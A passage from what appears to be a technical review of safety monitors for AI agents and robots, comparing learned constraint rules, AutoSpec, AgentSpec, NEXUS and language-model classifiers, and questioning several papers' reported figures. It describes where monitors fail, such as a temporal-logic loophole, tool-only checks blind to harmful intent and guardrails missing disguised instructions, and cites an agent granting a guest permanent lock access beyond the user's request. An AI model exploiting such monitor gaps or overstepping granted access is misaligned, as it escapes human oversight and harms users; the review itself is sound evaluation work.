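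| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

They conclude that the method tolerates violations in up to 20% of demonstrations. The overlap falls steadily, but the rules show two opposite kinds of error. At 10% and 20%, the learned forbidden region grew, so a monitor would block more harmless moves. At 30%, it shrank to a strip at the top of the map, and a monitor would let the agent into up to 60% of the true forbidden region. Anyone with a map could see this difference, which is an advantage over a network's score.

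The experiment is preliminary, with a single map and a rule that needed only two comparisons. Like the coordinate rules for the grid with holes, the learned rule would be useless on another map. Better predicates would help, and some newer work looks for them in images. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) presents a method that learns readable constraints on keypoints (selected points in a scene) and adds a safety margin for motion prediction errors.

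### Rules about the order of events

Some safety requirements concern the order of events, such as "make a backup before deleting anything". Temporal logic can express them because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns temporal rules through a contest between two programs.

The first program is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. A formula's score is the share of the agent's earlier runs that the formula rejects, but the score drops to zero if the formula rejects any demonstration. Longer formulas lose points. The second program trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the best formula so far. If the agent finds a way to earn reward that the demonstrators never used, the next formula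 has to rule it out. At the end, Cho and colleagues keep the formula whose agent acts most like the demonstrators.

The experiments tested *ILCL* on four simulated tasks, using 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. They compared it with three methods that learn numerical constraints on single steps and two that imitate demonstrators by dividing a task into stages. In the settings used for training, *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate on every task.

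The new settings were harder, with a navigation area 1.5 times as large, a wavy surface to wipe, and peg holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. The methods other than *ILCL* broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one imitation method on the wiping task, where its robot often got stuck at the start. *ILCL* again did best, but on the peg task its agents still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs. A run counted as a violation even if the agent broke the rule for only a moment, and most violations were slight. Training also treated the learned formula as a soft limit, which the agents could exceed for more reward.

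Another test in the paper is more relevant, because a monitor would enforce the formula strictly. For one learned formula per task, Cho and colleagues took 1,000 runs that obeyed the formula and counted how many broke the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red areas, and avoid blue areas until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue areas in that order | 18.5% |
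| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and do not touch the surface before them | 0% |
| Peg in hole | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 11.2% |

The formula for the first navigation task matches the true rule almost exactly. It requires a distance of 0.205 from red areas and 0.267 from blue areas, while the true rule requires 0.2 and 0.25. The formula for the second task has a loophole. Its outermost operator is "until the agent reaches red", and an "until" statement is satisfied as soon as its final condition holds. An agent that starts in a red area therefore satisfies the formula without ever visiting green or blue. Many readers may not know enough temporal logic to find this loophole.

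Cho and colleagues helped every method by giving it the features that appear in the true rules. On a physical robot arm, the learned peg rule also worked for holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees, after up to four hours of new training for each angle.

### Learning from good runs alone

If the demonstrators' goals are unknown, the learner cannot work out which shortcuts they chose not to take. It has only a set of good runs, and the simplest formula that fits them all is "true", which permits everything. At the other extreme, a formula could permit only the recorded runs.

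Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, avoid both extremes by limiting the formula's length and then making it as strict as possible. The formula must accept every recorded run, and no other formula within the length limit may accept all those runs while permitting a strictly smaller set of behaviors. Suppose an agent always makes a backup before its first deletion. The method would choose "no deletion until there is a backup" over "true", because "true" permits every run.

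This does not guarantee safety. The strike-out method does, because its strictest rule is unique and contains every real requirement. Here there may be several strictest formulas, each permitting something that the others forbid, and the algorithm returns only one. A good run never contradicts a rule that permits too much, and Gold proved in 1967 that, for a class of rules this rich, no number of good runs can ensure that a learner eventually settles on the correct rule.

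Roy and colleagues tested their algorithms on 12 common temporal patterns, using 10,000 ten-step runs for each. The better algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the true pattern in five cases. In the other seven, its formula allowed some runs that the true pattern forbids, so a monitor using it would miss violations. The limits on length and computing time may explain some of these failures, but a lack of data probably does not.

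They also applied the method to 10,000 runs of a simulated drone. Under one formula, the drone either always glides or never glides, and under another, it never changes its yaw (the direction it points in) without also changing its roll (its sideways tilt). Both formulas usefully describe how the drone flew, but nothing suggests that breaking either pattern would be dangerous. A monitor that enforced the first formula would stop a gliding drone from switching on its motor, even to avoid a crash.

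### Avoidance without danger

Knowing the demonstrators' goal reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the workers all went left to buy coffee, but the model included only distance, adding a rule against the path under the crane would still make their behaviour 98 times as likely. The calculation compares only the explanations in the model, so it cannot show that the real reason is missing.

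Demonstrators may also avoid an action because they cannot perform it. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count such inability as a constraint. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour because of a speed limit and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared because its engine is too weak. Both limits help to predict what the car will do, but only the first is a safety rule. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled operators whose controls prevent them from moving a robot smoothly along several axes at once, so their demonstrations are slow and jerky. A constraint learner could easily infer from them that smoother and faster movements were forbidden.

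Poor choices by the demonstrators would cause a similar problem. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues expect that their method would learn constraints that make those choices look optimal.

### One behaviour, several constraints

Even perfect demonstrators may not reveal which constraint they follow. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and picks each half the time. It may have no preference and no constraint, or it may strongly prefer B but be subject to a rule that limits B to half of its choices. More data of the same kind would not settle the question. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a more general result. Without constraints, and under standard assumptions, an agent's complete behaviour determines its rewards, apart from changes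 that never affect what it does. When a safety constraint limits what the agent does, many rewards that differ by more than such changes fit the same behaviour.

Most constraint learners therefore assume the rewards are known, but several constraints can still explain the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' survey shows a path that bends around the middle of a grid and three different forbidden regions, each of which would explain it. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest region that explains the detour. This is a sensible way to avoid forbidding more than necessary, but it is a preference for simplicity, and the true region may be larger.

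Qadri and colleagues proved that, because of a similar ambiguity, careful driving reveals the states from which hitting a tree is inevitable, and not the position of the tree. Even a driver who cares only about the tree has to avoid those states, so safe demonstrations cannot show which of the two the driver is trying to avoid. This hardly matters for a monitor on the same vehicle, which should block both the states where the vehicle has crashed and those where a crash has become inevitable.

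Dangers that nobody had a reason to approach are harder to infer. If only 1% of the likely paths across the building site pass an open pit, and all five workers avoid it, forbidding the pit makes their behaviour just 5% more likely. More workers would strengthen the evidence but would not affect Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, because their measure does not depend on the number of demonstrations. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm never adds a constraint that removes less than about 9.5% of the remaining probability, so a rare but fatal hazard could stay off the list even after a million safe runs. Lowering the threshold would allow rarer hazards onto the list, but the algorithm would also forbid more harmless places.

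### More informative demonstrations

Demonstrations of different tasks can resolve some of these ambiguities. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) divides the space into cells and generates paths that would have been better than the demonstrated ones. Each must contain at least one unsafe cell, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Suppose a shortcut crosses cells A, B and C. A demonstration that avoids the shortcut shows only that at least one of the three is unsafe. If demonstrators of other tasks travel through A and C, those cells are safe, so B must be unsafe.

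According to the survey, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to neural networks by looking for one constraint that explains behaviour across many tasks. Their guarantees require the true constraint to belong to a class that people specify in advance. Lindner and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without knowing the demonstrators' goals. They allow only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours and treat everything else as unsafe. This is similar to the guarantees from successful runs alone and has the same drawback, which is that nearly everything useful for a new task may be forbidden.

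A learner can also request the demonstrations it needs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each part of the space. It chooses start and goal positions that should lead a demonstrator to reveal more about the uncertain parts. The approach suits dangerous settings because nobody has to break the constraint. On the building site, the algorithm might request that a worker walk between two points on either side of the pit, so that avoiding the pit would require an obvious detour.

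*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines the set of all constraints consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour, since more than one may fit. It gives two algorithms that explore the environment efficiently to estimate this set, with bounds on how much data they need. The survey notes that this analysis mainly covers simple environments with discrete states, and that the exact conditions under which a constraint can be identified remain an open problem.

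Extra demonstrations can narrow down where people will not go, but they are much less useful for finding out why. A worker who takes a long detour around a crane may be avoiding falling loads or just mud, and asking the worker would settle which it is faster than watching many more crossings.

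## Learned rules and a language-model classifier tested on the same agent runs

Few experiments compare learned rules with an opaque classifier on the same records. For language-model agents, the main one is Ma and colleagues' test of *AutoSpec*, which repairs rules written by experts using people's verdicts on recorded runs. The repaired rules scored higher than the classifier on two sets of runs. But some of the published figures are inconsistent, and the advantage on the household-robot runs may not be real.

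### Repairing a rule from its mistakes

The method is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one program proposes a solution, another looks for cases where it fails, and the failures guide the next proposal. In each round, *AutoSpec* does the following:

1. It replays the labelled runs through the current rules. A run counts as flagged if any rule fires on any event in it.
2. It collects the dangerous runs that the rules missed and the safe runs that they flagged.
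3. It passes these mistakes to the ILP system ILASP, which looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every miss and of no false alarm.
4. It uses those predicates to generate candidate edits to the rules.
5. It scores every candidate on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

There are four kinds of edit. Adding a condition or an exception narrows a rule and removes false alarms. Dropping a condition broadens a rule, and adding a branch (a second rule alongside the first) catches cases the first rule misses.

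ILASP is given the mistakes but not the runs that the rules already get right, so its suggestions can easily introduce errors on those runs. The scoring in step 5 guards against this. Fixing a miss often creates new false alarms, so *AutoSpec* also tries combinations of edits that both broaden and narrow the rules. When Ma and colleagues allowed only single edits, the final F1 on the code runs fell from 0.98 to 0.72, and the search took ten rounds instead of four.

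*AutoSpec* ranks candidate sets of rules by F1 and breaks ties by precision. If two sets have the same F1, the one with higher precision has lower recall, so the tie-break favours the set that misses more dangerous runs. A team worried about irreversible harm would probably want to break ties by recall instead, which would be an easy change.

### A network rule in two rounds

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with 10 unsafe scripts and 15 safe ones. The starting rule flags every network call.

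In the first round, nine of the false alarms turn out to be scripts in which a package manager (a program that installs software) goes online. ILASP picks out the predicate "is a package manager", and *AutoSpec* adds it as an exception. In the second round, the remaining miss is a script that steals credentials. It reaches the network through a separate program that it starts, which the network-call predicate does not detect. ILASP finds two predicates that single it out, and *AutoSpec* adds them as a new branch. The result is:

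*An action is dangerous if it makes a network call and is not a package manager, or if it reads credentials and contacts an external host.*

The paper gives a precision of 0.75 after the first round. With nine scripts caught, that implies three remaining false alarms, and the other figures follow if the new branch adds none:

| Rule | Caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 15) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
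| Any network call | 9 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| With the exception | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| With the exception and the branch | 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Someone who knows the field might object to the exception because a package manager can install untrusted software, and the first half of the rule would now allow it. RedCode, the benchmark that supplied the unsafe code runs in the main test, has a category for such installations.

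The paper is also unclear about whether a rule can combine facts from different steps. It states that predicates joined by "and" must hold on the same event, but in its account of this example they hold at different steps. A rule limited to one event would miss an agent that reads a password at step 2 and sends it out at step 5, while a rule that can combine facts from anywhere in a run would flag a script that reads a password to open a local database and later downloads a public file. Engineers can work around this by writing a predicate that checks earlier steps, such as "the agent has already read credentials in this run".

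Another inconsistency in the example is that its list of mistakes for the second round still includes two package-manager scripts, which the exception from the first round should have removed. It is probably best to read the example as an illustration of the method rather than a record of what the program did.

### The runs and the scores

The code data consist of 191 runs in which an agent executed Python. The 91 unsafe runs came from RedCode-Exec, a set of risky programming tasks in 25 categories, with at most four runs per category. A language model, GPT-5.1-Codex, generated the 100 safe ones. These runs are very short, averaging 1.4 events. The robot data consist of 100 runs from SafeAgentBench, in which a simulated household robot carries out tasks such as fetching a laptop. Fifty-two were unsafe, and the runs averaged 5.1 events. People labelled each run as a whole, so the learner had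 to identify which event made it unsafe.

The opaque classifier was a language model that was given five safe and five unsafe runs as examples and then labelled the rest. The table compares it with the experts' starting rules, *AutoSpec*, and a version of *AutoSpec* that ranked predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using ILP.

| Runs | Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
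|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Starting rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| Code | *AutoSpec* without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| Code | *AutoSpec* | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot | Starting rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | Language-model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
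| Robot | *AutoSpec* without ILP | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Robot | *AutoSpec* | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

The starting rules flagged too much code and too few robot runs, and *AutoSpec* corrected both problems. Choosing edits at random did no better than leaving the rules alone. The search took only 20 seconds for the code runs and 12 for the robot runs on a laptop. Ten practitioners rated the learned rules easier to understand and change than the classifier's explanations.

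About half of the runs were unsafe, which makes precision look much better than it would in normal use. On the robot runs, the learned rules raised 4 false alarms in 48 safe runs, or about 8%. At that rate, if only 1% of runs were unsafe, one alarm in ten would be correct. Some users might reasonably prefer the experts' rules, which missed far more unsafe runs but raised no false alarms.

### Figures that do not fit together

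The counts suggest that the main table includes results on data that *AutoSpec* used to refine the rules, although Ma and colleagues say the table shows results on a separate part of the data.

In the code table, *AutoSpec* has a precision of 0.960 with two false alarms, which means it correctly caught 48 unsafe runs. It missed none, so its test set must have contained 48. Every other row implies 38. The classifier, for example, had 12 misses and a recall of 0.684, which is 26 out of 38. With 38 unsafe runs and the same two false alarms, the F1 of the learned rules would have been 0.974 instead of 0.980. That difference is trivial, but the different counts suggest that the rules and the classifier may not have been tested on the same runs.

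A more serious problem is that every row of the robot table implies a test set with 52 unsafe runs, which is all the unsafe runs in the data. A separate training set would therefore have contained no unsafe runs, and *AutoSpec* would have had no misses to learn from. *AutoSpec* most likely refined its rules on the same runs it was tested on.

Ma and colleagues also report how F1 rose on the training runs, round by round. It ended at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots, exactly the scores in the main table. The starting score for robots, 0.493, also matches the table. Scores on different data would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places, which again suggests that the main table reports scores on the training runs. A coincidence would be even less likely for code, because that search started from a minimal rule that flagged nothing rather than from the experts' rules.

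The results without ILP are puzzling too. On the code runs, this version scored 0.480, well below the 0.698 of the rules it supposedly started from. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the rules fit the training runs too closely. But precision and recall were the same on the training runs, at 1.0 and 0.316, so there is no sign of a closer fit. *AutoSpec* also never accepts an edit that lowers the training score. If this version started from the experts' rules, those rules must have scored no more than 0.480 on the training runs, despite scoring 0.698 on the test runs. Perhaps it started from the minimal rule instead, in which case the table exaggerates how much ILP helps. The paper's headline claim of "up to 4.8×" higher F1 does come from a search that started from the minimal rule. In the main table, the ratios are 2.0 for code and 1.4 for robots.

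### The separate test

In another, cleaner experiment, Ma and colleagues used a random 70% of the runs to learn the rules and tested the rules on the other 30%.

| Runs | F1 on the learning runs | Precision on new runs | Recall on new runs | F1 on new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.842 |

These are the best estimates of how *AutoSpec* performs on new runs. For code, its 0.957 is still far above the classifier's 0.813. For robots, its 0.842 is below the classifier's 0.881, though the classifier was scored on a larger set of runs.

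The robot test is also small, with only 30 runs. The percentages fit 18 unsafe runs, of which the rules caught 16, and 12 safe runs, of which they wrongly flagged 4. With two fewer false alarms, the rules' F1 would have been 0.889, which would have put them ahead again. In the main table, the rules made 7 mistakes and the classifier made 13, but even this difference could be chance. Two equally accurate monitors would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time if they made their mistakes on different runs. The robot results therefore give no good reason to think that either is more accurate.

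Because the runs were split at random, the code result may overstate how well the rules would handle unfamiliar dangers. Each category has at most four unsafe runs. If a test run came from a category with all four, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of the other three was among the learning runs. The rules may cover these 25 kinds of risk without helping with any others. Keeping whole categories out of the learning runs would test this.

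### Advantages for the rules

The classifier saw only ten labelled runs, while *AutoSpec* could learn from every run in its training set and also had the experts' starting rules and library of predicates. A language model could have received all of this in its prompt, or further training on the full set of labelled runs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they do not claim to beat every language-model classifier, but the size of the gap on code may be due more to the classifier having only ten examples than to a general weakness of opaque classifiers.

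The safe code runs probably also helped the rules. The prompts for GPT-5.1-Codex called for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe categories but did not trigger the security predicates, so rules made of those predicates should easily classify the runs as safe. The prompts did not fully work, since the starting rules still flagged 31 safe runs, but they made the test less like ordinary use, where harmless scripts often delete files and open network connections. Every unsafe code run also came from a benchmark, while every safe one came from a language model. A learner might therefore separate the two sources rather than danger from safety, as it might with the aircraft reports and airport maps in *World2Rules*.

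The table also shows the classifier at only one setting. On code, it raised no false alarms and missed 12 unsafe runs, so its threshold for flagging a run was evidently high. A prompt telling it to flag runs more readily might have caught several more unsafe ones while adding a few false alarms. Its threshold was lower on robots, where it raised nine false alarms and missed four unsafe runs. Comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate would show how well each monitor recognises danger, independent of its threshold.

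### Other results on RedCode and SafeAgentBench

*AgentSpec* tested hand-written rules on both benchmarks in 2025, with much better results for robots. In all ten hazard categories, the rules stopped every hazardous task that the robot would otherwise have completed, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59% to 54%. Yet rules of the same kind caught only a third of the unsafe robot runs in the *AutoSpec* experiment. This is probably partly because people wrote the *AgentSpec* rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. A single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the 250 risky tasks. For *AutoSpec*, Ma and colleagues collected new runs with another agent and counted a broad range of behavior as dangerous, such as ignoring the risk of a collision.

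On RedCode, the earlier rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run after receiving a risky instruction. In two categories they flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. Excluding those categories, they flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless.

*AgentSpec* also includes an experiment in learning rules without ILP. OpenAI's o1 model received a tenth of the risky cases as examples and wrote 25 rules for code and 10 for robots. The rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code and 96% of the remaining risky robot tasks. For robots, the paper calls the 96% "precision" and gives a "recall" of 71%, which it measured using safe tasks. The two names seem to be swapped, but F1 is about 0.81 either way. This is close to the 0.842 for *AutoSpec* on new robot runs, though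 the tasks and labels differ. *AgentSpec* gives no false-alarm figure for the code rules.

The mistakes were easy to diagnose by reading the rules. Some code rules protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar files elsewhere. A rule meant to stop a robot from pouring dangerously banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. *AutoSpec* could fix the second mistake by adding an exception if it had a suitable predicate.

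*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested *AgentSpec* rules and the trained classifier Llama Guard on SafeAgentBench tasks with disguised instructions. The rules missed about 80% of unsafe runs and Llama Guard missed about 40%, each with a false-alarm rate of around 3%. *AutoSpec* had not refined these rules, and refining them with labelled examples of such tasks might have narrowed the gap.

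### Stronger classifiers on other data

Classifiers given more training than Ma and colleagues' ten examples have scored well on other collections of agent runs. In *HazardAuditor* (2026), a second stage of training raised a classifier's macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.91 on recorded runs of agents that operate computers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs, so it is not directly comparable with the scores for *AutoSpec*.

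Scores from different datasets are a poor guide to which monitor is better. *OSGuard* (2026) reports that one monitor's accuracy was 84% on an earlier benchmark and 58% on a new one. Scores also vary by agent. In *HazardAuditor*, one classifier's macro-F1 was 0.93 on runs of Claude Code and 0.78 on runs of another agent, OpenClaw.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made their comparison fairer by giving every trainable monitor the same training data. Their monitor is a neural network that predicts how risk will develop over a run. Its F1 was 0.96 on new runs from the source it was trained on and between 0.75 and 0.83 on three other benchmarks. A competing monitor's F1 fell from 0.87 on the training source to 0.27 on one of the other benchmarks.

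The score of 0.96 may be inflated. The training data came from *SafetyDrift* (2026), which contains five to ten runs of each scenario, so some test runs may closely resemble training runs. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity also labelled 85% of its steps. A short set of logic rules with the same predicates could probably reproduce most of those labels. A test like this shows that a neural network can learn such rules, but not whether it recognises dangers the rules leave out.

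### What a fair comparison needs

No published test appears to compare a learned set of rules, a decision tree and a well-trained classifier on the same RedCode or SafeAgentBench runs. A decision tree would be the easiest to add. Ma and colleagues chose ILP over a tree because they wanted small, traceable edits to rules already in use, including what triggers each rule and what happens when it fires. That is a sensible reason to deploy *AutoSpec*, but not to leave a tree out of an accuracy test. With at most 24 predicates, an ordinary tree learner would finish almost instantly, and each path to a "dangerous" leaf would be a list of conditions joined by "and". If the tree did as well as *AutoSpec*, we could attribute the accuracy to the predicates rather than to ILP.

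*Agent-Sentry* (2026) comes close to the right design. It builds two detectors from shared structural signals in agents' runs. One is a large collection of decision trees, too complicated to read, and the other is a classifier with explicit rules. But some signals are available to only one detector, so a difference in accuracy could come from the signals as well as the method.

Outside agent safety, *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) makes a closer comparison between a readable decision tree and a language model. The task is to decide what a written rule, such as a condition for receiving a benefit, implies for a person's situation. Each question in the tree is in plain language, and a language model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The tree learner chooses the questions for which the model's answers best separate the training cases. On 8,276 test cases, the tree was right 67.7% of the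 time and used about three questions per case. The same model, asked directly for the decision, was right 68.2% of the time. The readable tree was therefore almost as accurate, but it had an advantage because Gao and colleagues fitted it to 5,243 training cases, while the direct method simply asked the model.

The readable tree still depended heavily on the model that answered its questions. A tree built from one model's answers was right only 47.9% of the time when a second model answered the questions. For one question, the first model answered "yes" in 199 of the 5,243 training cases and the second in 2,156. A safety rule that relies on a language model to evaluate its predicates could fail in the same way after the model is updated, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

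A fair test on agent runs would give each method the same labelled examples, expert rules and predicates. It would hold back whole categories of danger for testing, draw safe and unsafe runs from the same agents, and compare recall at the same false-alarm rate. The safe runs should come from ordinary work and be chosen without reference to the predicates. Some tests should also run with the monitor switched on, as in *AgentGuard*.

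Such a test would also need many more runs. Suppose one monitor makes 7 mistakes per 100 runs and another makes 13, as in the robot table, and they never fail on the same run. The test would need about 430 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking that a monitor rarely interrupts harmless work takes even more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

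## How many dangers rules can express: policy surveys and benchmark tests

To measure a monitor's coverage, researchers need a list of dangers or requirements to compare its rules with. They have mostly used the written policies that some agents must follow, or benchmarks whose harmful cases somebody else chose.

### Most benchmarks never state their rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for written policies in 80 safety and security benchmarks for language-model agents that use tools. Their search covered January 2022 to March 2026 and left out work on robots. A language model discarded papers that did not propose a benchmark, and the team checked the remaining 301 by hand.

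Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 19 (24%) gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together these are the 85% that state no concrete policy. Five benchmarks had general rules that a person could check against a trace, two had rules for single tasks, and five were unclear. All five with general rules tested agents with a narrow job, such as changing flight bookings, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules.

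A benchmark without a policy still has labels, so in principle one could infer the rules from them. Hong and colleagues planned to do this for 20 benchmarks but gave up, partly because the labels conflicted. In a benchmark about customer records, the agent is supposed to refuse, for privacy reasons, one question about whether a sales lead is qualified, but answer another that differs only in its opening words. A rule learner given both examples would either fail to fit them or learn an irrelevant rule about phrasing.

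### Requirements that do and do not fit in a rule

The team then examined three policies in detail. Two came with their benchmarks: τ²-Bench, which tests an airline's customer-service agent, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had no safety policy, so a language model wrote 50 requirements and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more. After the team removed sentences that did not constrain the agent's behaviour, 126 requirements remained across the three policies. The team judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

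Most of the 93 need only a simple check before a tool runs. Two of the airline's requirements, for example, fit in one logic rule:

*Cancelling a ticket is forbidden if the user does not own it, or if any part of the flight has already been flown.*

Both predicates are database lookups, and the rule covers every ticket and customer, so the counting limit on narrow rules is not much of a problem here. Only five requirements, all in the medical policy, need a program to track the order of events or where information goes.

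The other 33 requirements were of four kinds. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral and not giving medical opinions. Some forbid the agent from stating information that did not come from the user or a tool. Some set an order for a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest depend on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and no simple check can determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that an engineer could substitute a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay".

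### What the 74% leaves out

Code could enforce 59 of the 69 requirements (86%) in the two policies that came with their benchmarks, but only 34 of the 57 (60%) in the medical policy. The medical policy may be a better guide to dangers, because part of it came from a systematic search for things that could go wrong. That search produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and the team sampled 4% of them and then condensed the sample. The share of the full list that rules could express is unknown.

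The percentage also gives every requirement the same weight, whether it prevents a wrong prescription or an unfriendly reply, and it leaves out dangers that nobody wrote down. Hong and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because other engineers might find ways to enforce more requirements. This is reasonable for the three policies, but the bound does not apply to everything that could go wrong with an agent.

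Of the 34 medical requirements that code could enforce, the team implemented 23. Of the other 11, one was already in the benchmark and ten needed medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

People wrote all these checks, so the 74% shows how much of a policy a learner could find if it had the right predicates, but not how much it would find.

### Effects on task success

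To see whether the checks interfered with the agents' work, the team ran each benchmark with and without them. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
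| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations of the enforceable requirements necessarily fell to zero, because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. The change in task success is more informative. Task success rose in every row, but neither airline result is statistically significant, and GPT-5's airline improvement is one task out of 50. In the original version of the medical benchmark, the agent had two general-purpose tools instead of eight specific ones and reached 64% without any checks. The difference between that and 67% could easily be chance.

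Blocking actions can help an agent finish its work. Based on the traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent without checks often takes a forbidden action and stops there, with the task done wrongly. A check returns an error message that explains which requirement the action broke, and the agent tries something else. A readable rule has an advantage here over a risk score alone, which doesn't show the agent what was wrong with the action.

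### When harmful and harmless requests use the same tools

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, tested a monitor that reads an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The plan lists the tools the agent intends to call and details such as whether a step can be undone. Nine hand-written rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending, and further checks scan the inputs for passwords and sensitive file locations. The only learned part is a risk score, a logistic regression on nine features such as the number of steps and whether any step deletes something. The monitor can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision.

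NEXUS had an F1 of 0.861 on R-Judge, a public collection of labelled agent runs, and 0.591 on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. AgentHarm had 176 requests of each kind, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 0.667. The published precision (0.508) and recall (0.705) imply that NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful requests and about 120 of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing.

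The reason is that NEXUS saw only the list of functions that each request called for, not the request itself. Looking up someone's address and sending a letter takes the same two tools whether the letter is a birthday card or a threat. Every predicate about the tools then has the same value in both cases, so any rule built from those predicates flags both or neither. If a rule flags a fraction r of such pairs, its recall is r and its false-alarm rate is also r. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its precision is

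r / (r + r) = 50%,

however cleverly somebody chose the rule.

This is an instance of the limit Ray proved for all methods that use the same information. The learned score used the same plans and left F1 unchanged. A monitor that could read the letter might do much better, and real traces include what the agent wrote. But a few lines of code can't evaluate the predicate "the letter is threatening".

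### What the learned score adds

On 128 synthetic plans, F1 was 0.949 with or without the score. But the score raised the accuracy of the choice between the four responses from 37% to 64%, by correctly changing 35 responses from "ask the user" to "block". A fixed rule that blocked any plan with a critical violation would have made the same 35 changes, perhaps along with some mistakes, so this test does not show that anything had to be learned.

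On R-Judge, the full system caught seven more unsafe runs than the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues attribute most of the gain to another hand-written check, for permanent grants of access. In one run, a user wanted to let a guest in between 2 and 3 p.m., but the agent gave the guest permanent access to the lock. If they wrote the check after seeing this run, the score of 0.861 is slightly inflated.

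The best evidence for learning comes from a different experiment, in which retraining the score on R-Judge runs raised F1 on held-out runs from 0.848 to 0.892. Experience of the right kind of run seems to help, but the system learned weights for nine features rather than a new rule.

Better predicates helped more than learning did. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 runs in which the danger came from a combination of steps, such as reading a private file and later sending its contents elsewhere. NEXUS missed all 95 when it judged each turn separately. They then added a memory of which sensitive items the agent had seen, which permissions it had gathered, how much it had spent and how often it had tried something unsafe. With this memory, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues designed both the runs and the memory, so there is little reason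 to expect perfect scores elsewhere.

A final test used 200 plans written without the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS scored 0.881 and GPT-4o scored 0.956. Some kind of intervention was needed for 165 of the plans, so flagging every plan would have scored 0.904. NEXUS also interfered with 16 of the 35 harmless plans. Its main advantage was speed, at about 0.2 milliseconds per plan compared with more than a second for GPT-4o.

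### Rules extracted from policy documents

Many organisations already have written policies, which could save people from having to think of every rule. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, used GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab. The handbook forbids unauthorised handling of confidential information, and one of the resulting rules is:

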